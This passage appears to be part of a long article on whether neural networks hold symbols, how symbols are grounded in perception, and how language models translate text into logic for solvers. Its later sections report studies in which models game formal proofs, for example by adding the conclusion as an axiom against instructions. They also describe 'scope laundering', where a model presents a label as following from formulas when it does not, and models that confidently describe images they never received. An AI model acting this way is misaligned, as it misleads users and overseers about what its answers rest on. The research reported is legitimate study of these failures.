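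3. Software adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's result is as close as possible to the encoder's vector over many lists.
4. The researchers put the equation in place of the encoder and count how often the decoder still produces the whole correct answer.

With bidirectional roles, the decoder was right at least 99.98 per cent of the time in each of ten runs. Left-to-right roles did badly, presumably because reversing a list depends on how far each letter is from the end. The researchers then repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks. The bidirectional equation averaged at least 97.3 per cent in every combination, and the control did badly throughout. The neighbour scheme did worse than the bidirectional one despite having 729 possible roles rather than 21, so the success doesn't come merely from having more adjustable parameters. When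 the task was to sort letters alphabetically, so that their original order didn't matter, the equation with a single role worked well, which suggests that the networks store order only when the task requires it.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

The main test used GPT-OSS, a language model whose internal numbers OpenAI has published. It had six tasks in four areas:

- **Arithmetic:** problems such as 7 + −6 × 3.
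- **Logic:** choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises, such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters".
- **Code:** predicting what a short Python function does to a list of letters.
- **Language:** turning a sentence into the passive, into the present tense or into a question.

GPT-OSS has 25 layers, and each layer produces a vector for every token. The researchers fitted one equation per layer, then replaced all the vectors for the part of the prompt that varied between problems. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "second letter of the list x" or "adjective modifying the object". The equations also worked best when the researchers assumed that each token's vector also held the earlier tokens, each with its own role.

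With these roles, GPT-OSS did almost as well with the equation's vectors as with its own. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 per cent, in arithmetic. But orderly representations do not guarantee sound reasoning. GPT-OSS got about a quarter of the logic problems wrong even with its own vectors.

### Editing one part at a time

If a vector really is a sum of bound pairs, one can exchange a single pair and leave the rest alone. Writing v for the vector of a list or of one pair:

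v(Q, M, Z) − v(third: Z) + v(third: U) = v(Q, M, U)

The researchers made such edits directly to GPT-OSS's vectors. Given −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the pair for 3 and added the pair for 8, and the model answered −34 instead of −14. Edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. They could also change a role, so that after reading "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model continued as though the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. These results are stronger evidence than a good fit because they show that the model's answers depend on the parts.

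Perhaps such an edit only moves a word from one numbered place to another, without regard to grammar. To test this, the researchers used pairs of sentences like these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth place to eighth in both sentences, but the grammatical change differs. If only position mattered, the edit for one sentence would work on the other. In sentences with prepositional phrases like "behind the tutor", the edit for the other sentence worked at most 7 per cent of the time, while the correct edit worked at least 94 per cent of the time. In sentences with relative clauses like "who the professor stops", the edit for the other sentence worked up to 61 per cent of the time, so position seems to matter as well.

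The model might also have memorised "doctor as subject" as a single unit instead of combining two parts. The researchers therefore fitted the equation without certain pairings and checked whether it could predict the vectors for those pairings. With two unseen pairings, guessing would succeed half the time. In a validation test, the equation succeeded 94 to 100 per cent of the time on five tasks but only 43 per cent in arithmetic, which might have seemed the easiest case. Perhaps there are so few digits that a model could represent each one separately in each place.

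### What the symbols do inside the network

These experiments concern how a network stores structure, not how it builds and uses it. In an earlier paper, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, works out abstract rules. They found three sets of attention heads, the components that bring information from other tokens to the current one. Suppose the model reads "cup dog cup" and "sun pen sun", and then "hat key". Heads in the early layers convert the words into variables based on how they relate to each other, so "cup dog cup" becomes A B A. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable, A. Heads in the later layers retrieve the word that A stands for, "hat".

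In a follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), researchers trained networks from scratch on a similar task. Networks that saw few words and few rules first solved it with simple statistics, and developed symbolic mechanisms only after much more training. The emergence of these mechanisms did not depend on structure that designers had built into the network, which fits Sutton's argument well. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a similar finding for numbers in small networks, and *Why Neural Networks Can Discover Symbolic Structures* offers a mathematical account of how training can lead to representations that obey algebraic rules. LeCun's objection therefore applies to putting a solver inside the training loop, and doesn't rule out a network that learns symbolic structure by small steps.

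Both camps can cite the DISCOVER results. In 2015, according to Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for replacing rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors. Their side can argue that large vectors were enough and that the symbols emerged during training. Advocates of symbolic AI can answer that finding symbols in the vectors suggests that reasoning needs them. They can add that the symbols may have come from the training text, which was written by people who use symbols. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* also raises this possibility.

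The paper favours Smolensky's limitivism, the view that neural networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. Its best evidence comes from a test of how language models represent whole sentences. In the seven models tested, the vector for the full stop holds much of the information in the sentence before it, and the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. For sentences of varied structure, the network reconstructed 71 per cent exactly from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96 per cent from the equation's version of those vectors. The model's vector looks like a noisy copy of an exact structure, and the equation removes the noise.

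The noise matters most in deciding whether to keep a solver, because a solver applies ∀ the same way every time and nobody has shown that a network applies its inner symbols as consistently. The 90.3 per cent figure doesn't measure reasoning errors, since some edits may have failed because the fitted equation was slightly off. The researchers also suggest that inexactness may be useful because it could let a network combine strict rules with loose statistical patterns. First-order logic handles rules with exceptions badly, such as a rule about birds that doesn't hold for penguins.

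A simple program could do all the tasks perfectly, and people chose the roles in advance, so the experiments give little indication of how a model represents a contract or a medical history. Older tests also found that networks often fail on new combinations. In one, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. The paper suggests that a network may learn well-structured representations only for combinations in its training data, which would make the structure least reliable on unusual problems.

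The results also weaken Gubelmann's claim that language models have nothing to ground. That claim depended on there being no good reason to suppose that the models contain inner symbols, and fillers bound to roles are a fairly good reason. If these fillers count as symbols, Harnad's question applies to the network as well as to the solver. DISCOVER leaves this question open, because its equation describes how "spy" combines with "subject" but not how "spy" is connected to actual spies.

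## Tests of whether symbols are tied to the world

Testing whether a vector or word is connected to spies requires observing spies as well as symbols. A symbol that tracks something should change when that thing changes and stay the same when only other things change. Researchers can measure this without settling whether the symbol means anything to the system that uses it.

### A criterion that an observer can apply

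One proposal treats grounding as a practical judgment that one agent makes about another. Suppose A writes an encyclopedia of the world in a script that nobody else can read. The book records a great deal, but B can learn nothing from it until someone finds a short text in both A's script and B's language, like the Rosetta Stone. This short key is enough because both A's and B's words are already tied to the same world. If the book contained only random characters, a key that made it informative would have to hold all the information itself.

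The criterion compares two of B's expectations. Let f_A be a symbol that A uses and f_B a feature of the world as B understands it, such as the number of people in a room. B regards A's symbol as perfectly grounded if, for every value n and every history h,

Q(f_A = n | h) = Q(f_B = n | h)

Here h is everything B has observed so far, and Q is the probability B assigns. B must assign the same probability to A's symbol having the value n as to there being n people.

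Suppose A is in the room keeping count and B is outside. B is 90 per cent sure that the room holds three people and, because A can see them all, also 90 per cent sure that A's count is three. The two probabilities are equal, as the equation requires. Then B learns that the light is poor and that there is a very lifelike robot in the corner. B still thinks there are three people but now expects A to have counted four, so the equation fails. It also fails if A goes home and people then enter or leave the room. No real symbol is perfectly grounded in this sense, and the proposal's conclusion is that we should ask what a symbol tracks and in which circumstances.

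The equation must hold for every history. Two unrelated coins have the same odds before anybody looks, so the equation would hold for that history. It fails once B sees the first coin land heads, because B is then certain about that coin but still has even odds on the other.

Harnad could object that the criterion ignores what the count means to A. In one of the proposal's examples, A feels fear and disgust together only when cold, so B can use the combination to tell the temperature even if A has no concept of cold. The criterion therefore replaces Harnad's question with the more practical one of whether a system applies its symbols correctly.

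### Thirteen models and an imaginary object

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test grounding with a written task. The prompt describes an unknown object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. It asks what story the model would build around a kluben, what inner traits its warmth and elasticity would express if it had emotions, and how its warmth relates to its absorption of light. Thirteen models each answered five times, without seeing any example answers. GPT-4o then scored each answer out of ten on six criteria, including creativity, coherence and style.

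OpenAI's o3 averaged 56.6 out of 60, Gemini 2.0 Flash 54.2 and GPT-4o 53.4. A Llama model with only about 3 billion parameters averaged 50.2, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 48.4. Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, scored zero every time. An even smaller Llama model scored 6, 49, 0, 45 and 6 in five attempts. Oka numbered the answers to hide which model wrote them, but GPT-4o still graded its own answers, and Oka acknowledges that human graders should check its scores.

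Even with better grading, this would not test grounding, because klubens don't exist. No answer about them can be wrong, and the symbol has nothing to track. The high scores show that a model has learned how words such as "warm" and "soft" relate to other words, as Harnad would expect of a good text-only model. A perfect explanation of the grounding problem would prove no more, since the model's training text probably includes Harnad's papers and many of the replies to them.

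Harnad's zebra suggests a better test. One could describe an unfamiliar object to a model with a camera, put the object among others on a table, and ask the model to pick it out. Its answer should change if the objects are swapped around.

### From a camera image to a plan

A robot's predicates concern things that exist, so researchers can check them. In *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025), a predicate has a label, the types of object it applies to, and a classifier function that takes a state of the world and returns 1 or 0. The classifier ties the symbol to the world. Winograd wrote the equivalent by hand in SHRDLU. Many recent systems use a vision-language model for this, a language model that also accepts images.

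Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, tested this approach. For a scene with a cup and a table, it works as follows.

1. A program combines the predicates in a hand-written domain file with the objects in the scene to get statements such as (on cup table).
2. A template turns each statement into a question, such as "Is the cup on the table?"
3. The vision-language model receives the camera image and the question, and answers yes or no. The statements that get a yes form the starting state, and the program treats the rest as false.
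4. The planner works from these statements and never receives the image.
5. Before each action, the program asks the model about the action's preconditions, and afterwards about its effects. If an answer differs from what the domain file predicts, the program asks all the questions again and the planner makes a new plan.

Merler and colleagues compared the predicate method with having the same models choose actions directly from the image. The predicate method solved 46 per cent of the tasks with stacks of coloured blocks, while direct planning solved 9 per cent. In a simulated household, direct planning did better, solving 34 per cent of the tasks to the predicate method's 5 per cent.

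Much of the household result is due to the number of questions, since a task can require up to 120 answers. If a model got each answer right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 120 right about 30 per cent of the time (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30). At 90 per cent per answer, the chance would be about three in a million. The strongest models were nearly perfect at judging whether one block was on another, but in the household they scored below 90 per cent on "next to", "open" and "reachable".

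The program can recover from some errors by asking again, so its real chances are better than those calculated here. Errors about preconditions do the most harm. In one task, a model wrongly answered that an orange block was not at the top of its column, and the planner could find no legal plan. In another, a model mistook an open window for a closed one, so the planner instructed the robot to open it, a mistake that can repeat indefinitely.

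Merler and colleagues also tested one model with the camera image replaced by a blank one. The predicate method's success rate fell from 83 per cent to zero with the blocks, and to zero in the household. Direct planning kept its household success rate of 24 per cent, and its rate on the simplest tasks rose from 44 to 64 per cent. The direct planner still had some information about the scene, because it also received a written description of objects outside the camera's view. But direct planning had the better household score and depended less on the camera image, so a success rate alone cannot show that a system's symbols track anything.

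SkillWrapper starts with no predicates and invents them when the robot needs them, whereas people chose the predicates in ViPlan. When the robot tries out its skills, the current predicates sometimes give the same forecast for a successful attempt and a failed one. The system then prompts a model for a new predicate that would separate the two, and keeps it only if it helps to account for the whole record of attempts. This is close to the history of selection that Coelho Mollo and Millière require for reference, since a predicate is kept because it tracks something that affects whether a skill works. The model still judges each predicate from images, so the system has to tolerate some misreadings.

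### When text stands in for the picture

A model that accepts images does not necessarily use them. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. More than 60 per cent of the time, the models described the missing images without any sign of doubt, and their descriptions included car number plates and medical diagnoses. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy when the images were removed.

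Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed every leading model and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It had learned patterns in the wording of the questions, so a hospital that chose a system by its benchmark score might buy one that could not read X-rays.

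One suggested test is to compare a model's answers with and without the image. If the answers hardly change, the model isn't basing them on the image. The test can't show that a model interprets the image correctly, because a model that misreads it may also change its answers.

Training can reduce unsupported answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports training versions of ten models to decline when the image was blank or was not the one the question was about. The models gave unsupported answers in 45 to 88 per cent of such cases before training and in 3 to 18 per cent afterwards. The trained models always declined when the image was blank, but they sometimes answered when it was a real image of the right kind that didn't belong to the question. They also began to refuse some questions whose images were valid.

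Giving a model a blank image tests whether it uses the image at all. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tests what happens when image and text disagree. Xie and Alanwar gave six models an image of a marker on a ruled line and a sentence stating a range for the marker's position that didn't quite match the image. All six correctly relied more on the image when it was the more reliable source. But depending on the model, between 39 and 78 per cent of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence.

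Models do not always favour text over images. When Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, the models reported the colour in the picture 64 to 79 per cent of the time. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered this rate by only 4 to 9 percentage points.

Models can also follow the words over the sound of a voice. Xie and Alanwar's VoxParadox test includes examples such as a young adult's voice saying "I am an elderly adult". Twelve models gave the answer that fitted the voice only 6 to 31 per cent of the time, and the answer that fitted the words 64 per cent of the time. A shop that used such a model to decide Senior(x) over the telephone would often give the discount to anybody who claimed to be old.

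Networks that control robots directly can act on the image and disregard the instruction. Xie and Alanwar tested this in simulated scenes by replacing the instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene. One network followed the new instruction 97 per cent of the time when its training scene had allowed ten different tasks, but at most 1 per cent of the time when each training layout had always been paired with a single task. In the second case it carried out the old task instead. Another network, tested on the layouts paired with a single task, followed the new instruction 28 per cent of the time and completed neither task 42 per cent of the time.

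They think a network's use of a source depends on how much new information the source adds during training, beyond what the network can get elsewhere. They base this on a pattern across three sets of tasks. When they tried to produce the effect deliberately, by painting a coloured square that identified the task into every training image, the network kept following the instruction. They think it had no need to learn the square because it could already use the instruction. If the explanation is right, anyone who wants On(cup, table) to track cups needs training scenes in which only the cup's position reveals the answer.

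### Where translation needs the senses

A robot can fail because it misunderstood the instruction or because it misread the room. In *UniPlan*, Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of failure. Their system handles requests such as "Wash the cloth on the couch and hang it on the drying rack" on a floor with 18 doors. GPT-5.2 looks at photographs of the relevant places and writes down the objects, the goal and starting facts such as (on_table apple table). Ordinary programs add the map and the robot's position, and a planner finds the route and the actions.

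The system succeeded in 83.75 per cent of attempts on average, whereas GPT-5.2 planning by itself averaged no more than 41 per cent in any of the four settings. The photographs were real, but a program simulated the actions and assumed that every movement worked.

| Cause of failure | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing facts about an object's state | 7.49% |
| Objects missed, or relations between them misjudged | 3.69% |
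| Relevant places not found | 3.06% |
| Instruction misunderstood | 2.03% |

The system misread the photographs (the first two rows) more than five times as often as it misunderstood the request. This comparison makes the translation look somewhat better than it should, because the requests were short and clear and the system already had a list of 79 predicates to choose from.

In Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026, *TESS*), a language model translates an instruction into predicates about a simulated home, and a program checks them against the simulator's record of objects and relations. One version completed between 71 and 85 per cent of tasks, depending on how much the tasks and objects differed from familiar ones. A task is unlikely to succeed if its goal predicates are wrong, so the model probably translated correctly at least that often, without any sensory input.

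Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that people born blind learn from language much of what sighted people know about how animals look, though they learn colour least well. Someone who has never seen colour can still translate "The banana is purple" into Purple(banana) without error, but needs a sighted person or an instrument to find out whether it's true. So for most instructions, Harnad's demand for sensorimotor capacity concerns the part of a system that applies the formula.

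The clearest exceptions are requests that depend on the scene. "Put the cup over there" can't be fully translated without seeing where the speaker is pointing. Ye and colleagues give a subtler example, in which someone asks for an apple and the right choice depends on its freshness if it is for eating, or its appearance if it is for decoration. When they replaced the photographs with text descriptions, the success rate fell from 83.75 to 72.5 per cent, partly because the descriptions left out details such as whether something was empty.

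Vague predicates are harder to assign to either translation or perception. A translator can write NextTo(cup, plate) without deciding how close counts as "next to". Somebody has to decide this before a camera can help, and doing so is part of working out what the user meant. The low accuracy on "next to" and "reachable" in ViPlan probably reflects this vagueness as well as poor visual recognition. More examples of cups and plates would help only if they also showed how people use "next to".

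Sometimes better vision would not help. *PDDL-ART* (2026) describes a task in which a robot has to open a cap and then put it back on. If the goal specifies only that the cap is on, it is already true at the start, and a planner can leave the cap alone. The model that writes the problem file has to infer that it needs another predicate, IsOpenedOnce, and a photograph of the finished task could not show whether that predicate is true.

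## How often a formula says what the sentence says

In logic benchmarks the text supplies every fact, so the system can't misperceive anything, and mistakes in meaning can come mainly from translation. Translation can fail in two ways. The solver may be unable to run the formula, for instance because a bracket is missing. Or the formula may run but differ in meaning from the sentence, so that the solver answers the wrong question.

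Logic-LM's repair step dealt only with formulas that don't run, and a later test shows the limits of such repair. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o turn 230 logic questions from the American law school admission test into programs for the Z3 solver. Without repair, 87.8 per cent of the programs ran and the system got 36.1 per cent of the questions right. With up to two rounds of repair, 97.4 per cent ran and accuracy rose to 45.7 per cent. After a third round, nearly all the programs still ran, but accuracy fell to 36.5 per cent. The changes in accuracy may be partly chance, but even at the peak more than half of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer.

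### Kinds of error

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, list the ways a formula can run and still be wrong. They drew on earlier research on students and language models, including an analysis of about 604,000 faulty translations by logic students, and added errors that arise only when a model translates several sentences together. The table gives simple examples of the main kinds.

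| Error | Original text | Faulty formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantifier | Holding companies hold several companies. | ∀x (Holding(x) → ∀y (Company(y) → Holds(x, y))) | Every holding company holds every company. |
| Wrong connective | All cats are animals. | ∀x (Cat(x) ∧ Animal(x)) | Everything is both a cat and an animal. |
| Reversed condition | All cats are animals. | ∀x (Animal(x) → Cat(x)) | All animals are cats. |
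| Dropped condition | Seniors get a discount. | ∀x Discount(x) | Everybody gets a discount. |
| Split predicate | Anna likes tea. Anyone who likes tea is calm. | Likes(anna, tea); ∀x (Like(x, tea) → Calm(x)) | The solver can't conclude that Anna is calm. |
| Dropped premise | Anna likes tea. Anyone who likes tea is calm. | Likes(anna, tea) | The solver has no rule about tea drinkers. |
| Invented premise | Ben bought a ticket. | Bought(ben, ticket); Attended(ben, concert) | Ben went to the concert. |
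| Conclusion as premise | Is Anna calm? | Calm(anna), listed among the premises | The proof takes one step. |

The example about holding companies comes from *Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026), which sorts errors by whether the formula is weaker or stronger than the sentence. A formula that is too weak usually leaves the user without an answer, because the solver reports that nothing follows. One that is too strong can lead to a proof of something false. The extreme case is a pair of premises that contradict each other, since in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

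A one-letter difference is enough to split a predicate, because a solver treats Like and Likes as unrelated. *Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts translation errors in the output of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. On PrOntoQA, 8.2 per cent of its translations gave one concept two names. On ProofWriter, 28.6 per cent left out a "for every". On ProverQA, another set of logic problems, 30.9 per cent turned "one or the other but not both" into ∨, which allows both.

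Much of this is notation, and a small model can learn it. Yu and colleagues trained small models to imitate larger ones that had been given a few sentences of advice, such as to write exclusive "or" with its own symbol. In seven of eight comparisons, this training carried over to unfamiliar problem sets better than training in which the larger model was given the correct formula for every problem.

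Larger models make fewer errors per sentence. Suo and Emami had GPT-4.1 translate 150 sentences from FOLIO twice, once with a list of predicates and once without, and had a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, translate them as well. Of the 434 formulas that a program could parse, experts found 29 that were wrong, or about 7 per cent. They may have missed some because another language model screened the formulas first.

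A FOLIO problem has about five premises and a conclusion. At an error rate of 7 per cent per sentence, about a third of the problems would contain at least one wrong formula if errors were independent (1 − 0.93⁶ ≈ 0.35). Not every error would change the answer, because a proof may never use the faulty formula, as happened with Karen and *Black Mirror*.

### What counts as correct

The experts' formulas aren't a perfect standard either. Suo and Emami found errors in the reference formulas for 16 of the 150 sentences. Many sentences also have no single correct formula. "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a book, possibly a different one. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) reports that audits of translation datasets have found more than one legitimate reading for up to 48 per cent of sentences.

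Even a sentence with one reading can be formalized with different predicates. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) give the example "Every student passed some exam". A translator could use Passed(x, y) to relate a student to an exam, use the single predicate PassedSomeExam(x), or represent grades and specify which ones are sufficient to pass. All three can be correct. But a system that used PassedSomeExam could not answer "Which exam did Maria pass?", because its formulas don't represent individual exams.

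Researchers therefore often check only the solver's final answer, not the formulas. Brunello and colleagues warn that this can miss faulty formulas, and that a wrong answer doesn't show which sentence was mistranslated or whether background knowledge was missing, as in the example of Harry and *Walden*.

### Single-pass and two-stage translation

Kim and colleagues looked for a more worrying cause of wrong formulas, which they call formalization gaming. A proof assistant checks the proof but accepts whatever axioms the model gives it, which are statements that a proof may use without proving them. A model that must produce a proof could therefore write axioms that make the proof easy. Kim and colleagues count an error as gaming only if it allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed. The risk seems greater for everyday text, such as a story about Olympic medals, because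 the model invents every predicate itself, whereas in mathematics a shared library fixes the meaning of many symbols.

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems. Of these, 203 came from FOLIO, where the answer is true, false or uncertain, and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, where it is yes or no. The model translated the premises into axioms in Lean and the conclusion into a theorem, then tried to prove the theorem or its negation. If Lean rejected the file, the model received the error messages and could revise it. In the single-pass version, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. In the two-stage version, it first wrote only the axioms and the theorem. A second call gave it those formulas and the original text, with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. They ran every condition three times.

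Lean accepted 87 to 99 per cent of the files in the single-pass conditions. The table shows accuracy among the accepted files and the share of definite answers (true or false, yes or no) that were correct.

| Model and method | FOLIO: accuracy | FOLIO: definite answers right | Multi-LogiEval: accuracy | Multi-LogiEval: definite answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single-pass | 85.3% | 93.8% | 72.2% | 98.2% |
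| GPT-5, two-stage | 69.9% | 70.5% | 59.1% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, single-pass | 86.6% | 93.9% | 70.5% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, two-stage | 76.4% | 78.2% | 65.7% | 82.8% |

When the single-pass models answered yes or no, they were nearly always right, but they often output that neither answer could be proved. This happened on about 27 per cent of the problems in Multi-LogiEval, all of which have a yes-or-no answer.

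To encourage gaming, Kim and colleagues told the models to prove that a conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false. The models could report failure. A stronger prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. If both proofs succeed, either the axioms differ between the runs or the premises contradict each other. On FOLIO, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and prompt. Most of these problems were faulty. For example, one story states both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. Without the faulty problems, at most four remained. Kim and colleagues conclude that neither model systematically gamed the single-pass task.

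Their evidence is weaker on whether the formulas were faithful. They had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the axioms behind 124 wrong answers from the single-pass runs, and it rated 95 of them faithful. But a valid proof from faithful, consistent axioms can't reach a wrong answer, so in each of those 95 cases the benchmark was wrong, the text had another reading, or the judge missed an error. The researchers checked 50 cases by hand and found six errors that the judge had missed. It also missed an error in another case, where DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in the conclusion with the predicate Adores, as if Max admired the design.

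### The two models' different faults

Splitting the task so that the model writes its axioms before it attempts the proof lowered accuracy, and the models made different kinds of errors. The aim of the split was to keep the translation faithful.

GPT-5 mostly added axioms in the second stage, against its instructions, and did so in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these runs. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Another 17 added common knowledge missing from the text, 13 added something with no basis in the text or in common sense, and 12 created a contradiction. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, those runs took more attempts, which suggests that it added axioms after a proof had failed. A program can catch this fault by comparing the two files.

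DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms. Its errors were already in its first-stage translation, so the two files matched and comparing them did not reveal the errors.

One FOLIO problem shows both faults. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The question is whether the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic Games, and the expected answer is true. The proof needs a rule that connects a place with an event held there:

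- HeldIn(lastOlympics, tokyo)
- WonAt(us, tokyo)
- ∀c ∀e ∀p (HeldIn(e, p) ∧ WonAt(c, p) → WonAt(c, e))

Replacing c with "us", e with "lastOlympics" and p with "tokyo" gives WonAt(us, lastOlympics). The original text omits the third line because English speakers don't need it.

GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place and the conclusion as a statement about an event. It couldn't derive the conclusion from the premise, so in the second stage it added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 then answered "uncertain", which the benchmark counts as wrong. DeepSeek-R1 used the same formula, wonMostMedals US lastOlympic, for both the premise and the conclusion, so the proof was trivial and its answer, "true", counted as right. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

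Kim and colleagues classify DeepSeek-R1's translation as unfaithful because it leaves out what the premise states. They are right about the words, but someone who says that a country won the most medals in Tokyo almost certainly means the Games, so the formula may be closer to the speaker's meaning than GPT-5's. The bridging rule isn't clearly better, since it is false as a general statement. Tokyo also hosted the Olympics in 1964, and from the same three lines plus HeldIn(games1964, tokyo), a solver would conclude that the United States won the most medals at those Games too, whatever the actual count.

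Part of the decline in the two-stage version may have occurred because the second stage couldn't send a bad translation back. Translations also varied from run to run. One run translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with ∃ and another with ∀. On FOLIO, GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 94 per cent of problems in a single pass, but for only 72 per cent in two stages. Seeing what the proof will need seems to help a model write the axioms, but it would also let the model cheat.

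### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Real documents leave more unstated than benchmark stories do. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from a contract with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither (neutral).

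The original labels reflected how a reader would normally interpret a contract. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, under which a passage entails a statement only if the passage cannot be true while the statement is false. This changed 89 examples from entailed or contradicted to neutral, while only 18 moved the other way. One passage, for example, allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement paired with it is that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Most readers would accept that, but it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

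The researchers then wrote modified versions of some statements, which brought the dataset to 610 examples, and tested five models. They compared three main approaches:

- In plain classification, the model reads the text and chooses a label.
- In formal reasoning by the model, it translates the text into formulas and then gives the label that a solver should return for them.
- In formal reasoning by the solver, Z3 processes the model's formulas.

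| Model | Plain classification | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 reasons over formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

All five models scored higher when they reasoned over the formulas themselves than when Z3 did the reasoning. Four of the five also scored higher with plain classification than with Z3. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48 per cent, so Z3 added little or nothing for three of the models.

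Wang and colleagues explain this mainly by unstated assumptions. A language model fills in what a passage leaves out, while Z3 uses only what the formulas contain. The errors fit this explanation. With plain classification, GPT-OSS labelled a neutral example as entailed in 17.4 per cent of all cases and an entailed example as neutral in 6.5 per cent. With Z3, the rates were 8.2 and 18.1 per cent respectively.

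Z3 lost on labels designed to match strict logic, but even the strict annotators took some links for granted. For instance, they counted "Recipient" and "Receiving Party" as the same party. The contract, like the story about the medals, leaves a link unstated. Unless the translator uses one name for the party or adds a rule connecting the two names, Z3 can't use a clause about one to prove anything about the other.

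Programs that didn't run also account for some of the difference. After three rounds of repair, 23.6 per cent of DeepSeek's programs and 15.6 per cent of Qwen's were still invalid, and they appear to count as errors in the table. Leaving them out raises Z3's score from 45 to about 59 per cent for DeepSeek and from 60 to about 64 for GPT-OSS, close to what those models scored when they reasoned over the formulas themselves. The correction is rough, since the passages that led to invalid programs were probably harder. Claude had no invalid programs, so its gap of 8.5 points is better evidence that missing assumptions matter.

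The prompt told the models to write down their assumptions, but this didn't solve the problem. One clause required each party to return materials on request. The model added permissions, further return obligations and a rule about which duties survive the contract, none of which the passage supported.

The models scored higher when they reasoned without Z3, but they often gave a label as though it followed from the formulas when Z3, given the same formulas, returned a different one. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. It affected between 15.3 per cent of GPT-OSS's cases and 52.5 per cent of Qwen's, though Qwen's figure falls to 28.6 per cent if invalid programs are excluded. They describe a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, in which the model is right more often but its answer doesn't follow from the formulas it appears to follow from. For a lawyer this could be worse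 than an ordinary opinion from a chatbot, because it looks like a proof.

### Translating the same problem twenty times

When a single translation is unreliable, a system can generate many, as Ni and colleagues did with the law school questions. Their system has the model write a plan in English that lists the people and things in the question, the variables for them and how each constraint should look. It then turns the plan into a Z3 program. The system repeats this twenty times, discards unusable programs and takes a majority vote among the rest.

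With GPT-4, voting alone raised accuracy only slightly, from 41.8 per cent for one translation to 45.1 per cent for a vote among twenty. A test called pruning helped much more. Each question has exactly one correct option, so a program that allows no option must contain a contradiction, and one that allows several must have lost or garbled a constraint. Discarding both kinds raised accuracy to 78.4 per cent.

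The twenty programs written for each question usually included a good translation. With GPT-4o, only about 39 per cent of individual programs gave the right answer, but at least one of the twenty did for 84 per cent of the questions. The method used about 125,000 tokens per question, compared with roughly 6,000 for a single attempt.

The test works because an exam question has exactly one right option. When a customer asks about a shop's discount policy, the policy may leave the question open. A system could still discard contradictory formulas, but it couldn't treat "nothing follows" as a sign of a bad translation. The test also wouldn't catch a model that misreads a word the same way every time and gives the same wrong answer twenty times.

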